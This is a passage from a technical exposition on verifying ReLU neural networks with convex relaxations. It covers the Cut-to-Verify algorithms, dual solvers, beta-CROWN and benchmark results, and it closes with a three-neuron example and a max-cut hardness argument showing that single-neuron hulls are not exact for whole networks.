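As with the ideal formulation, there is no need to write out the list. Given a point (x, y), the routine sorts the inputs by s_i and adds them to I in this order as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h. The resulting inequality has the smallest right-hand side in the list, so if y satisfies it, the point satisfies every upper bound. In the running example with x = (0.6, 0.3), input 2 comes first. Adding it would lower ℓ from 0.5 to −0.5, so I stays empty and h = 2.

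The formulation with z didn't need sorting, because comparing each s_i with the given z was enough. Here the routine also has to find the best z. Sorting takes O(n log n) time, but a full sort isn't necessary. The task is a *fractional knapsack problem*, which means filling a knapsack of capacity u with items of size w_i(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i), taking those with the lowest s_i first and only part of the last one. A weighted-median algorithm finds that last item by splitting the items at their median s_i, adding up the sizes in the lower half to see which half contains it, and repeating on that half. The number of items halves each time, so the algorithm takes O(n) time in total. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the version with sorting in their experiments.

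Their Corollary 1 extends this from one neuron to the network. If the weights are rational, the linear program that imposes the single-neuron hull at every neuron can be solved in polynomial time, even though it may have exponentially many constraints. This is possible because the *ellipsoid algorithm* doesn't need the full list of constraints. For each point it tries, it needs only a constraint that the point violates, if there is one, and the separation routine finds it. Since exact verification is NP-complete, the relaxation cannot be exact for every network unless P = NP.

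The ellipsoid algorithm is slow in practice, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two other algorithms on the separation routine. They call the approach Cut-to-Verify (C2V).

### OptC2V: cuts in a linear program

OptC2V works through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and an upper bound on each pre-activation, as the triangle method does. For each bound it

1. solves the linear program with a triangle at every earlier unstable neuron,
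2. runs the separation routine on each of these neurons at the solution and adds the most violated inequality,
3. solves the program again, and repeats the second step for three rounds in total.

OptC2V then discards the cuts and generates new ones for the next bound, because the useful inequalities depend on the objective being maximised. Each solve starts from the previous solution, which makes later rounds faster. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is stable, OptC2V skips the linear programs for it.

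The cuts also help later layers, because tighter bounds on one layer shrink the input box for the next and so strengthen the cuts there. If cuts in the first layer lower the upper bound on x1 in the running example to 0.8, as in the previous section, the neuron's two upper bounds become y ≤ 0.375·x1 and y ≤ 0.3·x2, and the bounds on the layer after it also improve.

### FastC2V: replacing one line in bound propagation

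Bound propagation has room for only one upper and one lower bound per neuron. FastC2V therefore doesn't add inequalities but replaces upper bounds, using the separation routine to choose the replacement. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Its unstable neurons are

- p = max(0, −x1 + x2 + 1)
- q = max(0, −x1 + 0.5)
- r = max(0, −1.5p + q + 0.5)

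and the output is q + r + 1. By interval arithmetic, p is at most 3, q is at most 1.5, and the pre-activation of r is between −4 and 2.

The backward pass is ordinary DeepPoly. The triangle gives r ≤ −0.5p + q/3 + 1.5, and substituting this makes the output at most −0.5p + (4/3)q + 2.5. In this expression, p has a negative coefficient and needs its lower bound, p ≥ −x1 + x2 + 1. The coefficient of q is positive, so q needs its upper bound, q ≤ 0.75(1 − x1). The result is

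output ≤ −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3,

which is 4 at the input (−1, −1).

The forward pass reconstructs the values that the relaxation gives the neurons at this input by treating the bounds from the backward pass as equations. This gives p = 1, q = 1.5 and r = 1.5. The relaxation overestimates r, which would be 0.5 in the real network.

Now the separation routine examines each neuron at these values. For p and q it finds no violation. For r, the weight of p is negative, so Ľ is at p = 3 and Ŭ at p = 0. The positions are 2/3 for p and 1 for q, so p comes first. Moving p to Ľ would lower ℓ from 2 to −2.5, so I is empty, h is p, and the inequality is

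r ≤ 2 − (2/3)p.

At p = 1 the inequality requires r ≤ 4/3, so the value 1.5 violates it. FastC2V replaces the previous inequality with this one and repeats the backward pass, which now gives 23/6, or about 3.83.

A linear program with all the triangles and the same interval bounds still gives 4 for this network, so one well-chosen line from the hull can give a tighter bound than the full triangle. But the improvement is small compared with the remaining error, since the true maximum is 3. Better neuron bounds help more in this case. If we use linear programs to bound the pre-activation of r, its range shrinks to [−2.5, 1.25], and the triangles alone give 3.5. The new inequality would then not help at the optimum, which is a good reason for OptC2V to keep the triangles and add cuts to them.

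The swap can also worsen the bound. The new line is lower than the old one at the point in question but may be higher elsewhere, and the maximum can move there. FastC2V therefore returns the better of the two bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that repeating the procedure did not improve the bounds further, possibly for the same reason, and used a single round in their experiments.

Each pass takes time proportional to the number of weights in the network, so FastC2V remains a propagation method. For each bound, it needs a few passes plus the separation step, while DeepPoly needs one pass.

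### How many more images they certify

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven networks from a public collection, using the first 1,000 test images for each network and excluding any it misclassified. They chose values of ε that earlier work had called challenging. Each algorithm has a natural counterpart without the new inequalities: DeepPoly for FastC2V and the triangle linear program for OptC2V. The table also includes results from an earlier paper for kPoly, which uses joint constraints on small groups of neurons. The last column gives the number of images on which a gradient attack failed, which is an upper limit on how many any verifier could verify. Times are averages per image.

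| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 506 | 911 |
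| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 | 482 |

On the 6x100 network, cuts more than double the number of images that the linear program certifies, from 201 to 429. FastC2V certifies more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks and takes less time on all of them. This is the clearest evidence that the barrier isn't just a theoretical limit, because a fast propagation method gets past the best bound that the triangle allows. (The triangle program in the table computes the bounds on every neuron by linear programming, as Salman and colleagues did.)

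The gains are largest on the first five networks, which were not specially trained for robustness. The triangle already comes closer to the limit on the last two, which were. OptC2V takes between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the program without cuts. The ratio is lowest on the largest fully connected network, where the triangle program alone takes 47 minutes per image.

For the convolutional networks, the linear programs were numerically unstable because some weights were tiny. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues treated weights and bounds below 0.00001 as zero in both linear programming methods. The certificates therefore apply to slightly altered versions of these networks.

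In their public comments, the NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* disagreed about how much it improved on earlier methods. One found its performance similar to kPoly's, which is fair for these results, since OptC2V certifies more images on five networks and slightly fewer on two. Another objected that the collection contains only one trained version of each network, so the improvement might be due to chance in training. The final paper includes a test with 16 randomly initialised versions of each of three architectures, over a range of ε, and FastC2V and OptC2V performed well across all of them. The same reviewer thought that an efficient separation routine for the tightest relaxation of a ReLU helped to complete the work on methods that relax one activation at a time.

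Even the tightest relaxation leaves a large gap. On the 6x100 network, OptC2V certifies about half of the 842 images on which the attack failed. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the rest, but later verifiers certified many of them.

### Verifiers since 2020

In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) tested their method on the same images with the same ε. They call the 6x100 network 5 × 100 because it has five hidden layers. Like kPoly, PRIMA constrains several neurons jointly, but it approximates their convex hull instead of computing it exactly, so it can handle many more groups of neurons. It certified 510 images, taking 159 seconds per image on average.

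*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) certified 699 of the 1,000 images on this network, taking 102 seconds per image. It uses only the triangle relaxation, which on its own had certified 201. The difference comes mostly from branching and better bounds on the neurons.

When a verifier splits on a neuron, each part of the problem gains an inequality, such as f(x) ≥ 0 for the active case. A linear program can include this inequality, but earlier bound propagation, which substitutes bounds backwards through the layers, had no way to include it. Wang and colleagues add each such inequality to the bound with a non-negative multiplier β. Every such β gives a valid bound, so the search doesn't have to converge, and a few gradient steps are enough to find a useful one.

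With the best multipliers and the best slopes for the lower lines, β-CROWN provably gives the same bound as the triangle linear program with the splits included, provided both use the same neuron bounds. Unlike a linear program with fixed bounds, β-CROWN can also adjust the neuron bounds during the search. It runs on a graphics processor, which handles many parts of the problem at once. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it certified 72.7% of the images in 7 seconds each, compared with 43.6% in 55 seconds each for OptC2V. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 73.2%.

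The comparison isn't entirely even. OptC2V ran on an ordinary processor without branching, and its developers say they did not fine-tune it. On the small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues used up to 80% of their allotted time on mixed-integer programs that tighten the neuron bounds. Still, splitting neurons and bounding each part with a weak but fast relaxation certified far more images than a single, much stronger relaxation did.

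Researchers have continued to work on tighter relaxations, but mostly in combination with these fast methods. According to *SoK*, GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and uses them in bound propagation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) starts from DeepPoly's bounds and adds a limited number of joint constraints. *Fit-LRP* (2026) fits linear relaxations to input regions with slanted sides and adds them to a recent version of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of β-CROWN. This reduced the total number of branches by 23% to 71%. In one comparison, 737 of 5,786 regions needed no branching with the new relaxation, whereas the version without it branched between 5 and 57 times on each.

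## Dual algorithms for the exponential family of constraints

OptC2V depends on a general linear programming solver. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, by De Palma, Behl and colleagues, replaces that solver with two new algorithms that solve the tighter relaxation on a graphics processor. It keeps the ideal formulation at every neuron, with z anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Why general solvers become the bottleneck

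Verifying one image can take thousands of linear programs, both to bound the neurons and to explore the branches of the search. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, explain why general solvers are slow at this. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, but a general solver often treats it as an arbitrary large matrix. In their tests, Gurobi also ran only on CPUs, whereas their own solvers handled several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. Stopping Gurobi early made the bounds much worse and barely reduced the running time, because each simplex iteration took so long.

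### The dual of one layer

Take one neuron and suppose we want to maximise a linear function c·x + d·y of its inputs and output. Write r_I(x, z) for the right-hand side of the ideal formulation's inequality for the subset I. We give each constraint a non-negative multiplier:

- α for y ≥ f(x)
- β_0 for y ≤ uz
- β_1 for y ≤ f(x) − l(1 − z)
- β_I for y ≤ r_I(x, z), one for every subset I except the empty and the full one

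The simple bounds L ≤ x ≤ U, 0 ≤ y ≤ u and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 stay as they are. The dual function is the maximum, over all x, y and z within these bounds, of

c·x + d·y + α(y − f(x)) + β_0(uz − y) + β_1(f(x) − l(1 − z) − y) + Σ_I β_I(r_I(x, z) − y).

We call this maximum D(α, β). For a whole layer, we add the same terms for each neuron, and for a network we repeat this layer by layer.

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. At a true input and output of the neuron, all the constraints hold, so every bracket is at least 0 and the expression is at least c·x + d·y. Its maximum D is therefore at least the true maximum. Because of this property, called *weak duality*, an algorithm searching for good multipliers can stop at any time and still return a sound bound.

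In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, the true maximum of 2y + x1 − x2 is 1. D is 2 when all multipliers are 0. Setting β_0 = 1.5 and β_1 = 0.5 cancels the terms in y and z and leaves 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, so D is 1.5, the big-M bound. Setting β_0 = 1 and the multiplier of y ≤ x2 − 0.5z to 1 instead leaves only x1, so D is 1.

Evaluating D is easy because the expression is linear and each variable has its own interval. A variable with a positive coefficient is set to its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient to its lower bound. In a network, computing the coefficients takes about as much work as the backward pass used in training, once the sums over the β_I are known. Two earlier dual methods for the triangle relaxation are harder to extend to the tighter relaxation, because each of their steps would require solving a linear program, in one case an exponentially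 large one.

Keeping the big-M constraints separate matters because their l and u may be tighter than the bounds the box implies. In a small network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, the subset inequalities without these tighter bounds give a lower bound of −1.286 on the output. Big-M with the tighter bounds gives a better lower bound of −1.227, even though the subset inequalities are supposed to be the stronger formulation.

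### Active Set

The dual has as many multipliers as the relaxation has constraints, so most of them have to stay at 0. The first algorithm, Active Set, stores only a few for each neuron:

1. Compute l and u for every neuron with fast propagation methods, and start with all multipliers at 0.
2. Take 500 steps using only α, β_0 and β_1, which brings D close to the big-M bound.
3. Find the x, y and z that attain the maximum in D. Run the linear-time separation rule on each neuron at this point, and add the multiplier of the inequality it returns.
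4. Continue with the larger set, adding two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to a total of seven.

At the current x, y and z, each bracket shows how D responds to its multiplier. In each step, the algorithm lowers the multiplier if the constraint holds with slack, raises it if the point violates the constraint, and then sets any negative multiplier to 0. De Palma, Behl and colleagues minimise the network's output instead of maximising it, so they take *supergradient* steps to raise a lower bound. A single step can make the bound worse, so the method needs many steps of decreasing size. At the big-M solution above, for example, a step of size 0.1 that includes the new multiplier raises D from 1.5 to 1.6.

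The bracket for β_I is r_I(x, z) − y, so the separation rule, which finds the most violated inequality, also finds the multiplier with the steepest immediate effect on D. In the running example, the big-M multipliers make the coefficients of y and z zero, and the algorithm then sets both variables to the upper ends of their ranges. At x = (1, 0), y = 0.5, z = 1, the rule returns I = {2}, the inequality that lowers the bound to 1.

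This point generally isn't a solution of the linear program, even when the multipliers are optimal. An ordinary cutting-plane method would solve the program before separating, but waiting has little benefit here. Adding inequalities every 300 or 600 steps instead of every 450 made little difference, and adding them early tended to help slightly. The choice of inequality mattered much more, since randomly chosen subsets barely improved on the triangle relaxation.

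Each neuron has its own subset I, so a convolutional filter has to change as it moves across the image. Standard deep learning software doesn't support this, so De Palma, Behl and colleagues wrote their own implementation. On their test networks, it needed 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than writing out the layer as a full matrix.

### Saddle Point

Active Set's memory use grows with the number of inequalities it keeps, so the available memory limits how tight the bound can get. The second algorithm, Saddle Point, can use the whole family without storing it.

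This is possible because the individual β_I never matter on their own. If we expand Σ_I β_I(r_I(x, z) − y), they appear only in a few totals:

- the sum of all β_I
- for each input i, w_i times the sum of β_I over the subsets that contain i
- the sum of β_I·Σ_{i∈I} w_iĽ_i
- the sum of β_I·Σ_{i∈I} w_iŬ_i

The second total can be summed over all neurons of a layer because they share the same inputs, so memory grows only with the number of neurons. But an ordinary step could change exponentially many β_I at once, and updating the totals would then take exponentially long.

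*Frank–Wolfe* methods avoid this. At each step, they pick a corner of the permitted region and move part of the way towards it. Saddle Point first caps the sum of each neuron's β multipliers, including β_0 and β_1, at μ. At every corner of the resulting region, each neuron has at most one positive β multiplier, equal to μ. The best corner puts μ on the most violated constraint, which the separation rule finds in linear time. Moving a fraction γ of the way multiplies every β by 1 − γ and then adds γμ to the chosen one. The totals change in the same way, so the update needs only one new term per neuron. The algorithm doesn't store the individual inequalities, though a neuron's totals may combine 1,000 different ones after 1,000 steps.

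Saddle Point also keeps running averages of x and z, computed in the same way, and solves the separation problem at these averages. At the end it discards them and evaluates D.

If the cap excludes the best multipliers, the bound remains valid but can't reach the value of the relaxation. In the running example, the best multipliers add up to 2, and with a cap of 1 no choice of multipliers gives a bound below 1.5. De Palma, Behl and colleagues set each cap to the sum of the multipliers from the initial big-M or Active Set run, or to a small constant if that sum is 0. The big-M multipliers in the example happen to add up to 2 as well.

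### Bounds, times and memory

In their first experiments, De Palma, Behl and colleagues measured bounds without branching. They used a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs and ordinary training, and bounded how far each of the nine wrong logits could exceed the correct one for 2,567 images at ε = 1.125/255. The dual algorithms ran on one GPU, and Gurobi ran on four CPU cores.

With only the big-M multipliers, the dual algorithm came close to the triangle bound in about a tenth of Gurobi's time. Active Set with 600 steps gave better bounds on average than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, in about one-twentieth of the time. It still gave tighter bounds in less time on an ordinary processor. Running it two or four times as long improved the bounds significantly. The comparison is a little unequal, because Gurobi added only one cut per neuron while Active Set could use up to seven. De Palma, Behl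 and colleagues limited Gurobi to one because repeatedly solving the enlarged programs took too long.

Saddle Point was rarely worth using for short runs. It caught up as the runs got longer, and when it started from a brief run of Active Set, it gave tighter average bounds than Active Set in the same time.

Saddle Point's lower memory use helped on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 7,000 ReLUs each. Storing one subset for each neuron in the second layer takes 49 million entries, and the graphics processor could hold only one extra inequality per neuron for Active Set. Active Set's bounds were looser on average than Gurobi's with one cut. With enough steps, Saddle Point gave tighter bounds than both, in a fraction of Gurobi's time.

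The possible gain depends on the network. On an MNIST network trained for certification, the single cuts improved less on the triangle relaxation, and *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* reports that Active Set needed 2,500 steps instead of 600 to improve on Gurobi's bounds by a comparable amount.

### Tighter bounds or more branching

A complete verifier can spend its time computing tighter bounds or exploring more branches. De Palma, Behl and colleagues tested this trade-off on three CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756), each with 100 true properties to verify. Earlier researchers had chosen the values of ε so that the triangle relaxation couldn't prove a property without branching, which makes this a favourable test for tighter relaxations.

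The table gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit. The first row is Gurobi's own search on the big-M model, with cuts from the ideal formulation. The other methods all use BaBSR, which chooses the neuron to split by a quick estimate of how much the bound would improve. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, so the hardware may differ.

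| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's search with ideal cuts | 3,228 s; 226; 82% | 2,501 s; 101; 64% | 3,339 s; 435; 91% |
| Gurobi, triangle and one cut per neuron | 949 s; 1,572; 15% | 762 s; 514; 6% | 800 s; 392; 2% |
| Big-M dual | 827 s; 68,582; 19% | 534 s; 35,877; 12% | 253 s; 9,347; 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 s; 9,472; 7% | 170 s; 1,873; 3% | 227 s; 2,302; 2% |
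| β-CROWN | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6 s; 205; 0% |

The cuts worked well on the small MNIST networks of Anderson and colleagues, but they fail here when Gurobi is the solver. The comparison between the big-M dual and Active Set best isolates the effect of the relaxation, because both use the same kind of algorithm, the same branching rule and the same hardware. The tighter relaxation does better on all three networks, but by very different margins. On Wide, it needs 19 times fewer subproblems, but each takes about six times as long, so the total time falls by two-thirds. On Deep, it needs four times fewer, but each takes 3.6 times as long, so the total time falls by only about a tenth.

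De Palma, Behl and colleagues used this trade-off to choose the method during the search. Suppose each split improves the bound by 0.1 on average and Active Set improves it by 0.2. Active Set then saves about two levels of splitting, which shrinks the search tree by a factor of about 2² = 4, so it is faster overall if it takes less than four times as long per subproblem as the big-M dual. The program estimates both improvements as it runs and uses the big-M dual where the tighter bound wouldn't save time overall. This reduced the average times slightly, to 415, 163 and 200 seconds.

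Tightening further soon stopped saving time. With 600 steps instead of 100, the times under this rule were 360 seconds on Base, 181 on Wide and 148 on Deep, which was faster for two networks and slower for one. With 1,650 steps, all three were slower than with 100. Saddle Point with 1,000 steps was competitive only on Base, at 382 seconds.

β-CROWN shows how far the opposite approach can go. On Base, it examined 54 times as many subproblems as Active Set but needed less than half a millisecond for each, compared with about 45, and finished in roughly half the time. On Deep, it even needed fewer subproblems, although its relaxation of each neuron is weaker. The likely reason is the bounds on the neurons. Active Set took them from fast propagation methods and left them there, while β-CROWN can tune them along with everything else.

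Better branching also helped. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues kept the triangle relaxation but replaced BaBSR with a rule that shortlists a few neurons, computes quick bounds for splitting on each, and picks the best. The average time fell from 823 to 546 seconds on Base, from 524 to 247 on Wide and from 234 to 32 on Deep. With further changes, their verifier took 309, 166 and 10.5 seconds, as fast as Active Set on Wide and faster on the other two. β-CROWN with the new rule took 118, 78 and 6 seconds. Wang and colleagues' comparison does not include Active Set with this rule, so it does not show how much the tighter relaxation would add to good branching.

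However, fast but loose bounds are not enough by themselves. When De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used plain bound propagation in the same search, without tuning it or passing information from one subproblem to the next, the search timed out on 53% to 84% of the properties.

Branching is useful even when the search has to stop early. On the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network where OptC2V certified 398 images at 105 seconds each, a triangle method with a few rounds of branching certified 401 at 2.5 seconds each. Active Set, which was allowed up to twice as many rounds, certified 434 at 7 seconds each. A tighter relaxation can therefore still help a search that branches, but without branching it certified no more images than the triangle relaxation did with a few rounds.

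The leading verifiers have mostly followed β-CROWN. The mixed-integer solver that supplies GCP-CROWN's cuts may happen to produce some of the ideal formulation's inequalities, but the search does not appear to include a dedicated step for the subset family or its separation rule.

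## A three-neuron network whose neurons are ideal and whose formulation is not

Most of the relaxations in the previous sections describe a network one neuron at a time. Three neurons are enough to show what this loses. Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and let

- h1 = max(0, x)
- h2 = max(0, −x)
- y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1).

The neurons h1 and h2 form the first layer, and y is the output of the second. Apart from the bias, this is the network we used in the first section to illustrate interval bounds. Since h1 + h2 = |x|, the last pre-activation is |x| − 1, and the true output is 0 for every x.

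Combining the ideal formulations of the three neurons gives a network formulation that is neither ideal nor sharp. It loses some strength within the first layer and some between the layers.

### Two neurons with the same input

The first layer has the eight inequalities

- h1 ≥ x,  h1 ≥ 0,  h1 ≤ x + 1 − z1,  h1 ≤ z1
- h2 ≥ −x,  h2 ≥ 0,  h2 ≤ −x + 1 − z2,  h2 ≤ z2.

Each line is ideal on its own. Every true point satisfies h1 − h2 = x. The point x = 0, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 with z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0 satisfies all eight inequalities but violates this equation. The true maximum of h1 − h2 − x is 0, but the relaxation gives 0.5.

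It can't give more than that. Eliminating z1 leaves h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, and averaging the two lower bounds on h2 gives h2 ≥ −x/2. Together, these bounds imply h1 − h2 − x ≤ 0.5.

Every point in the convex hull of the true points satisfies h1 − h2 = x, but the false point does not, so the relaxation is larger than the hull and the formulation is neither sharp nor ideal. The false point is a corner of the relaxation with z1 = ½, because it is the only point that satisfies h1 = x + 1 − z1, h1 = z1, h2 = −x, h2 = 0 and h2 = z2.

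The formulation admits the false point because it allows a different mixture of inputs averaging to x = 0 for each neuron. For the first neuron, an equal mixture of x = −1 and x = 1, where h1 is 0 and 1, gives an average output of 0.5. For the second neuron, x = 0 alone gives h2 = 0. A point in the joint hull needs a single mixture of inputs that produces both outputs, and no such mixture exists here.

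The relaxation is the intersection of two hulls, which can be larger than the hull of the intersection of the original sets. The true points (x, h1, h2) form a bent line from (−1, 0, 1) through (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and their hull is the flat triangle with those corners. The relaxation is a solid with volume 1/6. At each x it allows a square of values for (h1, h2) with side (1 − |x|)/2, while the hull contains only one diagonal of that square.

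The formulation doesn't require that exactly one of the two neurons be active. Adding z1 + z2 = 1 would impose this, but the false point would still be feasible with z2 changed to 0.5.

Adding the equation h1 − h2 = x makes the layer's formulation ideal. If we use the equation to eliminate x, the upper bounds become h1 ≤ z1, h2 ≤ 1 − z1, h2 ≤ z2 and h1 ≤ 1 − z2. If we then replace h2 and z2 by 1 − h2 and 1 − z2, every inequality compares two variables with each other, or one variable with 0 or 1, so all variables are 0 or 1 at the corners of the feasible region.

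The joint hull of neurons that share inputs is rarely this easy to write down. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies two ReLU units that share one scalar input, and compares their joint hull with the larger set defined by their individual hulls. Under certain conditions, every point of the joint hull is a weighted average of one point from each end of the input's range, which gives an exact linear formulation with extra variables. Our network doesn't meet these conditions because its hull also has a corner in the middle of the range, at x = 0.

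### Two layers

For the last neuron we need a box around its inputs. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so the box is [0, 1]² and the pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1 appears to range from −1 to 1. The ideal formulation has four upper bounds, one for each subset of the two inputs:

y ≤ z3,  y ≤ h1,  y ≤ h2,  y ≤ h1 + h2 − z3.

Without z3, the hull's upper bounds are y ≤ h1 and y ≤ h2. The true output is always 0, but the relaxation of the whole network allows y = 0.5, at x = 0 and h1 = h2 = 0.5. This is the largest y it allows, because 2y ≤ h1 + h2 and the first layer's upper bounds sum to h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The point is again a corner of the relaxation, now with all three binary variables at 0.5.

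Big-M also gives 0.5. The input (0.5, 0.5) is on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where big-M is as tight as the single-neuron hull. The two bounds differ only after branching. If a solver fixes z1 = 1 and leaves the other bounds unchanged, the ideal formulation gives y ≤ 1/3, with the maximum at x = 1/3, while big-M still allows 0.5. Branching on z3 instead gives the correct answer immediately with either formulation.

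The exact hull of the first layer doesn't remove this error. The point x = 0, h1 = h2 = 0.5 satisfies h1 − h2 = x and is halfway between the true points for x = −1 and x = 1, so it belongs to the hull. The error again arises because the two hulls use different mixtures to form the same point. In the first layer's hull, (0.5, 0.5) is a mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the last neuron outputs 0 at both. In the last neuron's hull, it is a mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the outputs are 0 and 1, even though the network never produces (1, 1).

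A tighter bound on the last pre-activation removes the error. As in the first section, solving a linear program over the first layer gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, so the last neuron is stable and y = 0.

| Quantity to maximise | True maximum | Ideal neurons over boxes | With the exact hull of the first layer | With LP bounds on the pre-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 − x | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

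So the two errors need different remedies. LP bounds can't repair the first, since the pre-activations x and −x already have exact bounds. The first error can also loosen the bounds on later neurons. Suppose we add a neuron h3 = max(0, x + 1) to the first layer, which is always active and so equals x + 1. We also add a neuron max(0, h1 − h2 − h3 + 1) to the second layer. The pre-activation of this last neuron is 0 for every x, but a linear program over the individual hulls bounds it only between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier would therefore treat the neuron as unstable and allow an output of 0.5.

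### Ideal over which inputs?

This is consistent with the theorem that the single-neuron formulation is ideal, because the theorem is about a neuron whose inputs can be anywhere in a given box. In a network, a later neuron's inputs are all functions of the same x.

In the example, the pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce make up the two sides of the unit square that meet at (0, 0). The box also contains the rest of the square, and the false output comes from the corner (1, 1).

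Anderson and colleagues prove that the extended formulation, which splits the input into an inactive and an active copy, is ideal over any bounded polyhedron D, provided that the inactive copy lies in D scaled by 1 − z and the active copy lies in D scaled by z. We can therefore let D be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the convex hull of the L. The active copies then satisfy h1^on + h2^on ≤ z3. Since y = h1^on + h2^on − z3, this gives y ≤ 0, which is exact.

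The LP bound worked for a similar reason. It established that h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which cuts the false corner off the box. Bounding a pre-activation trims the domain in one direction, given by the neuron's weights.

A general polyhedron takes more computation to use than a box. Separation over a box takes linear time because each coordinate of the active copy can be chosen independently, which an inequality like h1 + h2 ≤ 1 prevents. D may also be hard to compute. After several layers, the convex hull of the possible outputs may have a huge number of facets, and optimising over it answers verification questions about all the preceding layers.

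Even the exact convex hull of the reachable inputs can be too large, because reachable sets are usually not convex. If the last neuron were max(0, h1 − h2), its true output would always equal h1. But the triangle D contains (0.5, 0.5), where the neuron would output 0, so a convex relaxation over D must include a point with h1 = 0.5 and y = 0. For some networks, every method that relaxes one layer at a time has errors of this kind.

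### Why no efficient description is exact for every network

One equation and one bound were enough to repair the formulation of the three-neuron network, but no polynomial-time routine can make such repairs for every ReLU network unless P = NP. Such a routine would take any network and any point, and either confirm that the point is in the network's hull (the convex hull of all true combinations of inputs and neuron outputs) or return a valid inequality that the point violates. The ellipsoid algorithm could then use the routine to maximise any linear function over the hull in polynomial time. The maximum over the hull equals the maximum over the true points, so this would solve verification, which is NP-hard, in polynomial time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues write that the tightest relaxation of an entire network is "no easier than the original verification problem".

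The relaxation built from single-neuron hulls can be solved in polynomial time, so unless P = NP it cannot be exact for every network. The three-neuron network proves this without that assumption. The complexity argument also shows that, unless P = NP, no other family of inequalities with fast separation can give an exact relaxation for every network. Even checking a single proposed inequality is hard, because deciding whether y ≤ 0 is valid for a network is itself a verification problem.

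Depth isn't necessary for this. Earlier hardness proofs used networks with many hidden layers, or with one hidden layer and more outputs than inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard (at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution) even with one hidden layer and one output. If the inputs to such a network range over a box, that box is the exact domain of every hidden neuron, so the difficulty comes entirely from neurons that share inputs rather than from the interaction between layers.

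*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example of this, a network that can be built from any graph. The network has one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each node. For each edge between nodes i and j, it has two neurons, max(0, x_i − x_j) and max(0, x_j − x_i), which are h1 and h2 from our example with x_i − x_j in place of x. The output is the sum of all the neurons, which equals the sum of |x_i − x_j| over the edges.

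This sum is convex in each input, so we can move each input in turn to one of its bounds without lowering the sum, and some maximum has every x_i at 0 or 1. At such a point, the output is the number of edges whose endpoints have different values. The maximum is therefore the size of the graph's largest cut, which is the greatest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes. Computing this number is NP-hard.

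The relaxation is easy to solve, but it does not generally give the size of the largest cut. The single-neuron hulls imply that the first neuron of each edge is at most x_i and the second at most 1 − x_i, so each edge contributes at most 1. If every input is ½, each neuron can output ½, and every edge then contributes exactly 1. The relaxation therefore returns the number of edges for every graph. For three nodes that are all connected to each other, it gives 3, although the largest cut has two edges. For 100 such nodes, it gives 4,950, although the largest cut has 2,500 edges.

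Describing the two neurons of an edge jointly doesn't change this, because an edge with both inputs at ½ can still contribute 1, as the average of the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any one edge of a triangle can be cut, but no assignment cuts all three, and only a constraint that covers several edges can rule that out.

### One copy for every activation pattern

A whole network can have an ideal formulation. We can give each pattern of active and inactive neurons its own copy of the input and its own binary variable, and require the binary variables to add up to 1. The proof for the two states of a single neuron also works for these patterns.

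For the three-neuron network this is a very small model. There are eight combinations of z1, z2 and z3, but two patterns cover the whole interval, one for x ≤ 0 and one for x ≥ 0. With weights λ⁻ and λ⁺ that add up to 1, the formulation is

- x = x⁻ + x⁺
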